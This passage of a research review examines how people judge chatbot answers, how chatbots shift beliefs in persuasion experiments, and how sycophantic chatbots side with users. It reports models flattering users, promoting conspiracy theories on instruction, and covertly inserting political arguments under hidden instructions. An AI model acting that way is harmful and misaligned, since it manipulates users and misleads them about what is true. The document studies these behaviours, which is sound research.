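The design also removed one way people normally judge an adviser. The researchers chose the questions so that each student had been wrong on about half of them, so agreeing with the student was no sign of a good assistant. In ordinary life, people who know a subject well can test a chatbot on it and judge it by the mistakes they recognise. Earlier studies of human advice found that people could sometimes judge advisers without feedback, partly in this way. The experiments therefore probably understate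 how well people detect errors in subjects they know. But people can also miss errors in those subjects. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, a 2025 experiment with community health workers in India, found that the workers accepted more than half of a chatbot's wrong answers, even when the right advice was fairly clear.

### Longer answers and confident answers

Without feedback, people judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. Participants saw a question and a model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Chatbot users don't normally see those probabilities.

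Steyvers and colleagues looked for two gaps between models and the people reading their answers. The first, the calibration gap, is the difference in how closely their confidence matches the answers' accuracy. If someone gives each answer in a batch a 90% chance of being right, and 60% are right, she is off by 30 points. The calibration error is the average of these errors across all batches, weighted by batch size. People's calibration errors were much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

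The second, the discrimination gap, is the difference between how well the models and their readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' explanations were more confident in the right one only 59–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models had some information about which answers were doubtful that did not reach the reader.

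In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the third kind, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

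The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that alone wouldn't make the length of an explanation a better sign of whether an answer is wrong.

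People thought answers that began "I am not sure" were less likely to be correct than those that began "I am sure". This helps them only if the chatbot uses unsure wording more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the confidence attached to AI advice doesn't match its accuracy. The researchers had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice that appeared to come from an AI system. They had scripted the advice, which was right on 10 of the puzzles, and labelled each piece as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label fitted the advice, with high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven the labels were reversed, and on the other five the label was medium.

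Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence labels matched whether the advice was right, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. A high-confidence label made people more likely to drop a correct answer for a wrong one, and a low-confidence label made them more likely to keep a wrong answer when the advice was right. The matching and reversed labels came with different puzzles, always in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result. People also rated advice as more useful when it was labelled high-confidence, and this affected their ratings more than whether the label was accurate.

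It is unclear how well today's models could supply honest labels. Steyvers and colleagues found a useful signal in the models' internal probabilities. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear difference between the confidence that models gave to their right answers and to their wrong ones. The models also tended to give an answer more confidence when it was their own than when it came from the user. Until designers solve this, a user has little reason to treat a chatbot's assured tone as evidence. (How displays of uncertainty might help is a question for designers.)

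### A warm manner and a search engine within reach

All of these experiments prevented people from looking things up or asked them not to. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 participants check whatever they liked. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could use a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

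Half the participants, chosen at random, got a neutral chatbot, and the rest got a warm one. The warm version gave the same information but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

Yazan and colleagues found that when a chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm. They conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But warmth raised the odds of agreement by nearly as much when the chatbot was right, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree whether or not the answer is correct. It had no clear effect on how many questions people got right. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that people were more likely to come round to an assistant's answer when it opened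 with flattery, but they did not assign flattery at random, so they could not show that it was the cause.

The search button didn't stop people from relying too much on the chatbot. Checking was mostly a fixed habit, with 82 people opening at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions and 63 never opening any. There was no clear difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. People were more likely to look at ordinary web pages if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but this suspicion led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

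People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, but the researchers had chosen questions on which search results tend to mislead, so web search may help more with other questions. One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The chatbot sometimes answered with a mosquito, but the correct answer was a tigress shot in India. People who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, but a given person did no better on the questions where she used them more. People who seek a second opinion from an AI may just be more accurate to begin with.

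In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open outside pages. Pyae's survey found no relationship between reported trust and reported checking. The experiment is a reason to doubt that result, because recording what people do is a better test than asking them. However, Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after the task, and people who had just caught the chatbot in a mistake may have lowered their ratings.

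The researchers measured what they called chatbot literacy by asking people how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "hallucination", "token" and "large language model". People who said they were more familiar with the terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and no worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so the researchers suggest that they judged what they read more carefully. Knowing the terms may just be a sign of longer experience with chatbots, and the experiment can't show that teaching them would help. But people who felt familiar with the topic of a question were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it.

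### Trust without evidence of accuracy

Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that trust in a chatbot often comes from the conversation itself. They name four sources: fluent language, signs of a social presence such as empathy, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. A chatbot can have all four and still be wrong. Trust in an autopilot or a factory controller, by contrast, usually comes from training and a record of performance that operators can observe. People also tend to infer other good qualities from one, so a polite chatbot seems competent. Text-only chat may increase trust too, because people feel less judged and talk more freely without a face on the screen.

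Gulati and Oliver propose thinking of chatbots as "highly skilled salespeople" who serve the company that deploys them. They base this on earlier research, not a new experiment. The studies of length, confidence and warmth partly support their claim about psychology but don't address their claim about companies' motives. A chatbot designed purely for the user's benefit could still win more trust than it deserved by being pleasant and articulate.

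Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young Swedes and Norwegians as they used My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks. Participants who approached it as a search tool were often disappointed by its answers, while those who saw it as a social chatbot were more tolerant of imprecision and judged it more kindly. Some said that talking to it came more naturally after a month, but getting used to a chatbot is not evidence that its answers are accurate.

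Friendliness also put some people off. One participant compared My AI to "a system to stroke one's ego", and others disliked its adverts or worried about what Snapchat did with their messages. Nobody formed a strong bond with it. The participants came from the researchers' own networks, so the study is better evidence of how such reactions arise than of how common they are. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, found no significant link between how human-like they thought ChatGPT was and how much they trusted it.

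That counts against any simple rule that more human-like chatbots are trusted more. But surveys can miss influences people don't notice. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it, and 4 of those 7 said the warmth made them more doubtful.

### Where mistakes show up quickly

In everyday life, people aren't shown the correct answer after each conversation, but with some tasks they can find out fairly soon how good a chatbot's help is. One of the Snapchat participants reported making "a banger carbonara" from My AI's instructions, and he would have known within half an hour if the sauce had curdled. A programmer can run a chatbot's code to see whether it works, and someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it on a column she has already added up.

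Even when feedback is quick, it covers only part of the answer. A program can work on the examples the user tries and still fail on others or have a security flaw. Home-preserved beans can look and smell fine and still be unsafe to eat. The user also gets this feedback only by testing the answer on cases where a mistake would show.

With other uses, the result comes late or has too many possible causes. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples. Someone who rewrites her CV with a chatbot's help and hears nothing from ten employers can't tell whether the CV was the reason, because the jobs may have gone to people with more experience.

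People rarely find out from experience that a chatbot gave them wrong news. If a reader gets the wrong date or reason for a minister's departure, nothing she does that day is likely to reveal the mistake. She can check the source, but in the Reuters Institute's survey, fewer than half of those who use chatbots for news said they often did so. Personal advice is even harder to check. A man who stops speaking to his brother on a chatbot's advice won't find out what would have happened if he had called him instead.

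Many people use the same chatbot for all of these things, and if it gives them good recipes, they may be more likely to believe what it tells them about the news. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a run of correct answers made people easier to mislead afterwards, but the questions were all of much the same kind, so the experiments don't show whether trust carries over from one subject to another. Some of the Snapchat participants took recipes and recommendations from My AI but were reluctant to rely on it for scientific facts, because it gave no sources they could check.

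## How far do chatbots change what people believe?

The misleading assistant that talked students out of correct answers was mostly changing their opinions about puzzles. Someone who believes that the moon landing was faked, or that the minimum wage should stay where it is, may have believed it for years, and friends and family may agree. Experiments since 2024 have shown that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift such beliefs, often by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Many psychologists had doubted this was possible. How often chatbots shift such beliefs in ordinary use is much less certain.

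### How the experiments work

In the standard experiment, a participant first rates how strongly she believes a statement, usually from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign her to a chatbot instructed to change her mind or to one that discusses something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. After a few exchanges, she rates the statement again. The effect is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. Some researchers ask for another rating weeks later to see how much of the change remains.

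The unrelated conversation is needed because ratings change on their own. Someone who rates a belief at 95 may be feeling unusually certain that day, and will tend to give a slightly lower rating next time. This effect, called regression to the mean, is the same in both groups, so the subtraction removes it. The subtraction doesn't correct for participants who guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, though earlier research suggests that this is a small problem in online experiments.

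The researchers also pay everyone to have the conversation, so their results estimate the effect of a persuasive conversation but not how often people have one.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) made this kind of experiment famous. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's press summary, *EXPERT REACTION*.

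The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had found that the screening criteria in the paper did not match those in the published analysis. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%.

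The effect might occur because people defer to a machine they regard as neutral, warm to a patient listener, or give up when faced with so much text. To test these explanations, Costello, Pennycook and Rand removed these features one at a time in *Just the Facts* (2026). In the first of two experiments, 1,290 believers talked to GPT-4 under different conditions, including those in the table.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
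|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot told to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Without evidence, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it used stories and analogies and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Evidence and reasoning therefore seem to account for most of the effect, and the chatbot doesn't need to be told to persuade. However, the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points,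 so warmth or apparent neutrality may still have a smaller effect.

The second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 believers, included the unrelated conversation as a control. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after the unrelated one. A single message tailored to the person's reasons, with no conversation, had about 79% of the effect. Belief fell further among people who trusted AI more, but it still fell by more than 10 points among those with fairly low trust. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, so most still leaned towards believing the theory.

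A chatbot can only use evidence that already exists, and there may be very little in the first days after a shocking event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with a list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on factual argument and more on reasons to suspend judgment, so pointing out how little is known can evidently shift beliefs too.

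It is less clear whether debunking one theory makes people more sceptical of the next. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no difference in beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

### Does the evidence have to be true?

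If people respond to evidence, true claims might be easier to argue for than false ones, because they have better evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

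The chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it argued for a theory or against one. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points after it argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 points after it argued against one. But arguments against a theory produced more of the very large changes. They also had far more influence on what people said they would post on social media, perhaps because people are more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately suspect.

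When instructed to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. Part of the difference arose because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because the accurate facts led it to the opposite conclusion. When it did argue for the theory, it could still persuade people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so someone who checked each sentence might find no errors.

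The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to promote conspiracy theories, and raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince.

After the misleading conversations, the researchers had a chatbot correct the false claims in a second conversation. This brought belief below its starting level, but in ordinary life nobody arranges such a correction.

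### Politics: more claims, less accuracy

Chatbots change political opinions in much the same way, even though these depend on values as well as facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by about 9 points out of 100. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

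In these experiments, giving the model personal information about each user added less than half a point on average, although many people worry that chatbots will use such information to persuade. Model size mattered somewhat more, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but tuned differently after their initial training, differed by 3.5 points.

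Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies, and telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Chatbots may have an advantage over people here, because people can't produce two dozen relevant claims in a few minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive in writing than a group of expert humans that included four world champion debaters.

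The extra claims were less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model had to focus on evidence and 78% under the other strategies. When focusing on evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and may have run out of well-supported ones.

The errors were probably a side effect of making many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company that wanted only to persuade would therefore gain nothing from the false claims themselves, but might tolerate many of them. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the combination of model, tuning and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

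The number of claims a chatbot makes may matter less when it can answer someone's own reasons for a belief. In *Just the Facts*, the short replies contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have made the effect about 2.5 points smaller, but belief fell at least as far as in the standard version. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave may need to learn only that a rod along the top held it out.

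### Can a chatbot change moral judgments?

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, about the act in four cases and about a neutral topic in the other four. They then rated the act again, and once more about two weeks later.

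The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant first rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they rated it below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, the ratings it tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 straight after it and 6.8 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise, which came from only 26 of these people, averaged 3.2, then 4.4, then 4.7. Average ratings in the control condition hardly changed.

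Regression to the mean is a particular concern with this design, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway. The average control rating can hide this drift, because high ratings drifting down cancel out low ones drifting up. Teng and colleagues therefore looked at high and low control ratings separately, and neither changed significantly during the five-minute conversation. This suggests that the immediate effect was real.

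The lasting effect is harder to judge. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings also fell, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The gap narrowed, so some of the change seen after two weeks would probably have happened without any persuasion. The narrower gap also counts against the researchers' suggestion that the effect grew stronger with time.

"Moral values" in the title is also a broad term for what changed. Participants became somewhat stricter or more lenient about particular acts, but their views on how much punishment the offenders deserved changed little and inconsistently. The experiment also doesn't establish that participants failed to notice the influence. The researchers infer this from similar ratings of how likeable and convincing the two chatbots were, but people can like a chatbot and still notice which way it is pushing them.

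### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and the participant had to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave people a chatbot to use for whatever they liked, and instructed it to slip in an argument when it could.

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they already used. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service and were paid for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks, and paid them for each week in which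 they had at least ten conversations.

- The control group (1,106 people) used an ordinary chatbot.
- The covert group (1,422 people) used one with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- The open group (632 people) used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

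The secret instructions told the chatbot to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it. They expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic.

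After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned at least once. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the service for all three groups, and by the end the covert group's share had risen to 60%.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people's scores vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On the five-point answer scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. If the question about a basic income of $1,500 a month had been a referendum, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation by an estimated 21 points.

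The average effect was small partly because 40% of people never saw basic income mentioned. If the secret instructions had no effect on them, the whole average effect came from the other 60%, and the effect per person exposed was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 SD.

However, not every mention was an argument, since the chatbot sometimes hedged. Velez and colleagues therefore counted only people who had heard it argue its assigned side. Among those who completed the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. Dividing by 0.51 instead of 0.60 gives their own estimate of 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Rarity therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, but not the remaining factor of about five.

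One possible explanation is that the message was weak. In a typical covert conversation that named basic income, the sentences naming it totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation. The covert mentions were also asides in a conversation about something else, so the person had little reason to stop and think about them.

Timing probably matters as well. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but some of the covert remarks were weeks old by then. If the open effect faded at the rate seen in the British experiments, where about 40% was left after a month, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD, only about twice the covert effect per person reached. This comparison is rough because the rate of fading comes from other issues in another country. Velez and colleagues planned to measure the fading directly in a second survey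 four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. Hackenburg and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own results, because it was unclear whether people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. The field experiment is good evidence that the doubt was justified in the case of a company trying to slip one political message into unrelated conversations. Its design made persuasion easier than it would normally be, because people had few fixed opinions on the issue, the researchers paid them to keep talking, and the service steered them towards economics.

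Other design choices may have made the covert chatbot less persuasive than it could have been. It followed cautious instructions, and the researchers' software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. A company could give bolder instructions or train the model to be more persuasive. It could also slant answers slightly on many issues at once, though outside auditors would have more chances to notice.

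Velez and colleagues argue that bolder persuasion would drive users away. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. But they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The researchers were paying them, so the experiment can't show whether dissatisfied users would have left. They had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary customers.

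The conclusion is weakest for people who bring up politics themselves. Such conversations look rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. In the field experiment, the chatbot raised basic income in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, yet 60% of the group encountered it. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had an independent 0.51% chance of including an election question, about a third of such users would ask at least one. The true share is probably lower, because people who are interested in politics will account for many of these conversations. They also tend to be harder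 to persuade.

An earlier test on the same service suggests that a chatbot with a hidden aim could change opinions more when people are already discussing the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. They randomly assigned some to a version with secret instructions to stress social media's benefits for mental health, and the others to a balanced version. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the average effect of eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income. The effect fell to about 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD, too little to distinguish from zero, after nine.

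Survey experiments are therefore poor predictors of how much a chatbot will change the average user's politics over a couple of months. They are more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot which way to vote and reads a long answer. But the chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade, while an ordinary answer may present both sides. The experiments also don't measure how chatbots reinforce what someone already thinks.

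### When is it good to be persuaded?

Measuring only how far a chatbot moves people's opinions does not show whether they benefited. A man who stops believing the moon landing was faked, after hearing accurate answers to his own reasons for believing it, has gained something. A chatbot that talked him into the belief would get the same score on that measure. The important questions are whether he ends up closer to the truth and whether the reasons that persuaded him would hold up when checked.

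Feeling convinced by a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it is right. When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as persuasive for conspiracy theories as against them, and the people it misled had no reliable way to tell during the conversation. When told to stay accurate, it moved people more than twice as far away from conspiracy theories as towards them. So how much weight users should give to having been persuaded depends partly on instructions they normally can't see.

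Warning people that a chatbot will try to change their minds does little or nothing to weaken an accurate argument. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.1 points among participants who were warned and by 10.9 points among those who were not, a difference that could be due to chance. A warning also lets people look harder for what the chatbot has left out.

Political and moral questions often have no correct answer. Someone can still learn more about what a basic income would cost, or think of a consequence she had missed, and it can be good for her to change her mind as a result, in either direction. The Hong Kong chatbot argued for leniency or strictness depending on whether a person's rating was above or below 5, so two people discussing the same act could hear opposite arguments. Neither could tell which view was better from the side the chatbot took, though some of the considerations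 it raised may have been worth hearing.

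## What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side?

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Someone who half suspects that a friend treated her badly may be certain of it after ten minutes with a chatbot that takes her side. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates the user more than the case warrants.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. That is fairly easy to judge when someone says that Nice is the capital of France. It is harder with social sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines as excessive approval of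 a user's actions, views or self-image. If a man writes that he thinks he did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that he did what was right for him, it flatters him even though it disagrees with him.

### How a chatbot learns to agree

The usual explanation is that people rate agreeable answers more highly, so tuning a model on their ratings teaches it to agree.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training the company scores trial answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal,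 which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a change in weights can make a model more flattering. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.56. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

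OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Human ratings probably explain only part of chatbots' tendency to side with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three public datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. In another, the two figures were almost equal (15.8% and 14.3%). The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When users made unfounded claims about moral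 or personal matters, voters on a public comparison site clearly favoured agreement, while annotators recruited across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of pressure. Developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers, and a grader told to value supportiveness or social harmony may reward agreement. Training a small model with such graders raised its rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, compared with graders told to play those values down. Giving a finished model a profile of the user just before the question also raised the rate, by about 7 points on average across 14 models, which is a concern for chatbots with memory. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the model families it measured were already sycophantic before developers tuned them,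 and that tuning could raise or lower sycophancy.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts. One set was 3,027 requests for personal advice that had already been answered by people, mostly Reddit users but also a few professional columnists. A language model sorted the replies by whether they openly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, openly objected, or did neither. Among replies that took an open position, people endorsed the user's actions or plans 39% of the time and the 11 models about 87%.

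Another set came from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers had lost the vote, which set the human endorsement rate at 0%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Rates ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

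The paper's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), this figure covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It appears to be the average gap in percentage points, since the two gaps were 48 and 51 points. In relative terms, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did on the advice requests.

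The remaining set, which had no human comparison, consisted of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that openly took a position.

These percentages leave out the replies that took no open position, which were the majority. With those included, based on counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, the models openly endorsed the user in about 25% of replies to the advice requests, compared with 12% for people. The models openly objected in only about 3%, compared with 19% for people. The models therefore differed from people most in how rarely they told users they were wrong.

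A chatbot's approval can be hard to recognise. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. In the reply Stanford quotes, the chatbot called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

### What one conversation did

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data from 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writers. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of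 what the writer had done.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified, whatever the person told it. In all three experiments, participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the approving reply, on scales from 1 to 7.

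| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Neither a more neutral tone nor an AI label made a clear difference to these effects. People trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

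Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the approving chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They described the approving and disapproving chatbots as objective about equally often, so they apparently didn't notice that the approving one would have taken their side whatever they said.

### A quarrel told from one side

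Suppose a woman has a birthday dinner for eight and doesn't invite her brother. He hears about it from a cousin and stops answering her messages. She tells a chatbot that she only wanted a quiet evening and asks whether she did anything wrong.

A validating chatbot might reply that it was her birthday, that she was entitled to keep it small, and that she isn't responsible for his reaction. All of this may be true, but the chatbot has heard only her account and still treats the matter as settled.

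Another reply might say that it must hurt to be shut out over an evening when she meant no harm, and then ask who else was there and whether she had told him about it beforehand. This reply is also kind, and it doesn't say she was wrong. But if she answers that both of their sisters were there, she may begin to see why he is upset, and the chatbot can give better advice. If she answers that she invited only friends from work, the chatbot has better reason to tell her she did nothing wrong.

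In the live chats, the approving chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is one reason people became less willing to make peace.

### Objections to the experiments

Nobody in these experiments got the second kind of reply. The comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore compare approval with disapproval, and some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

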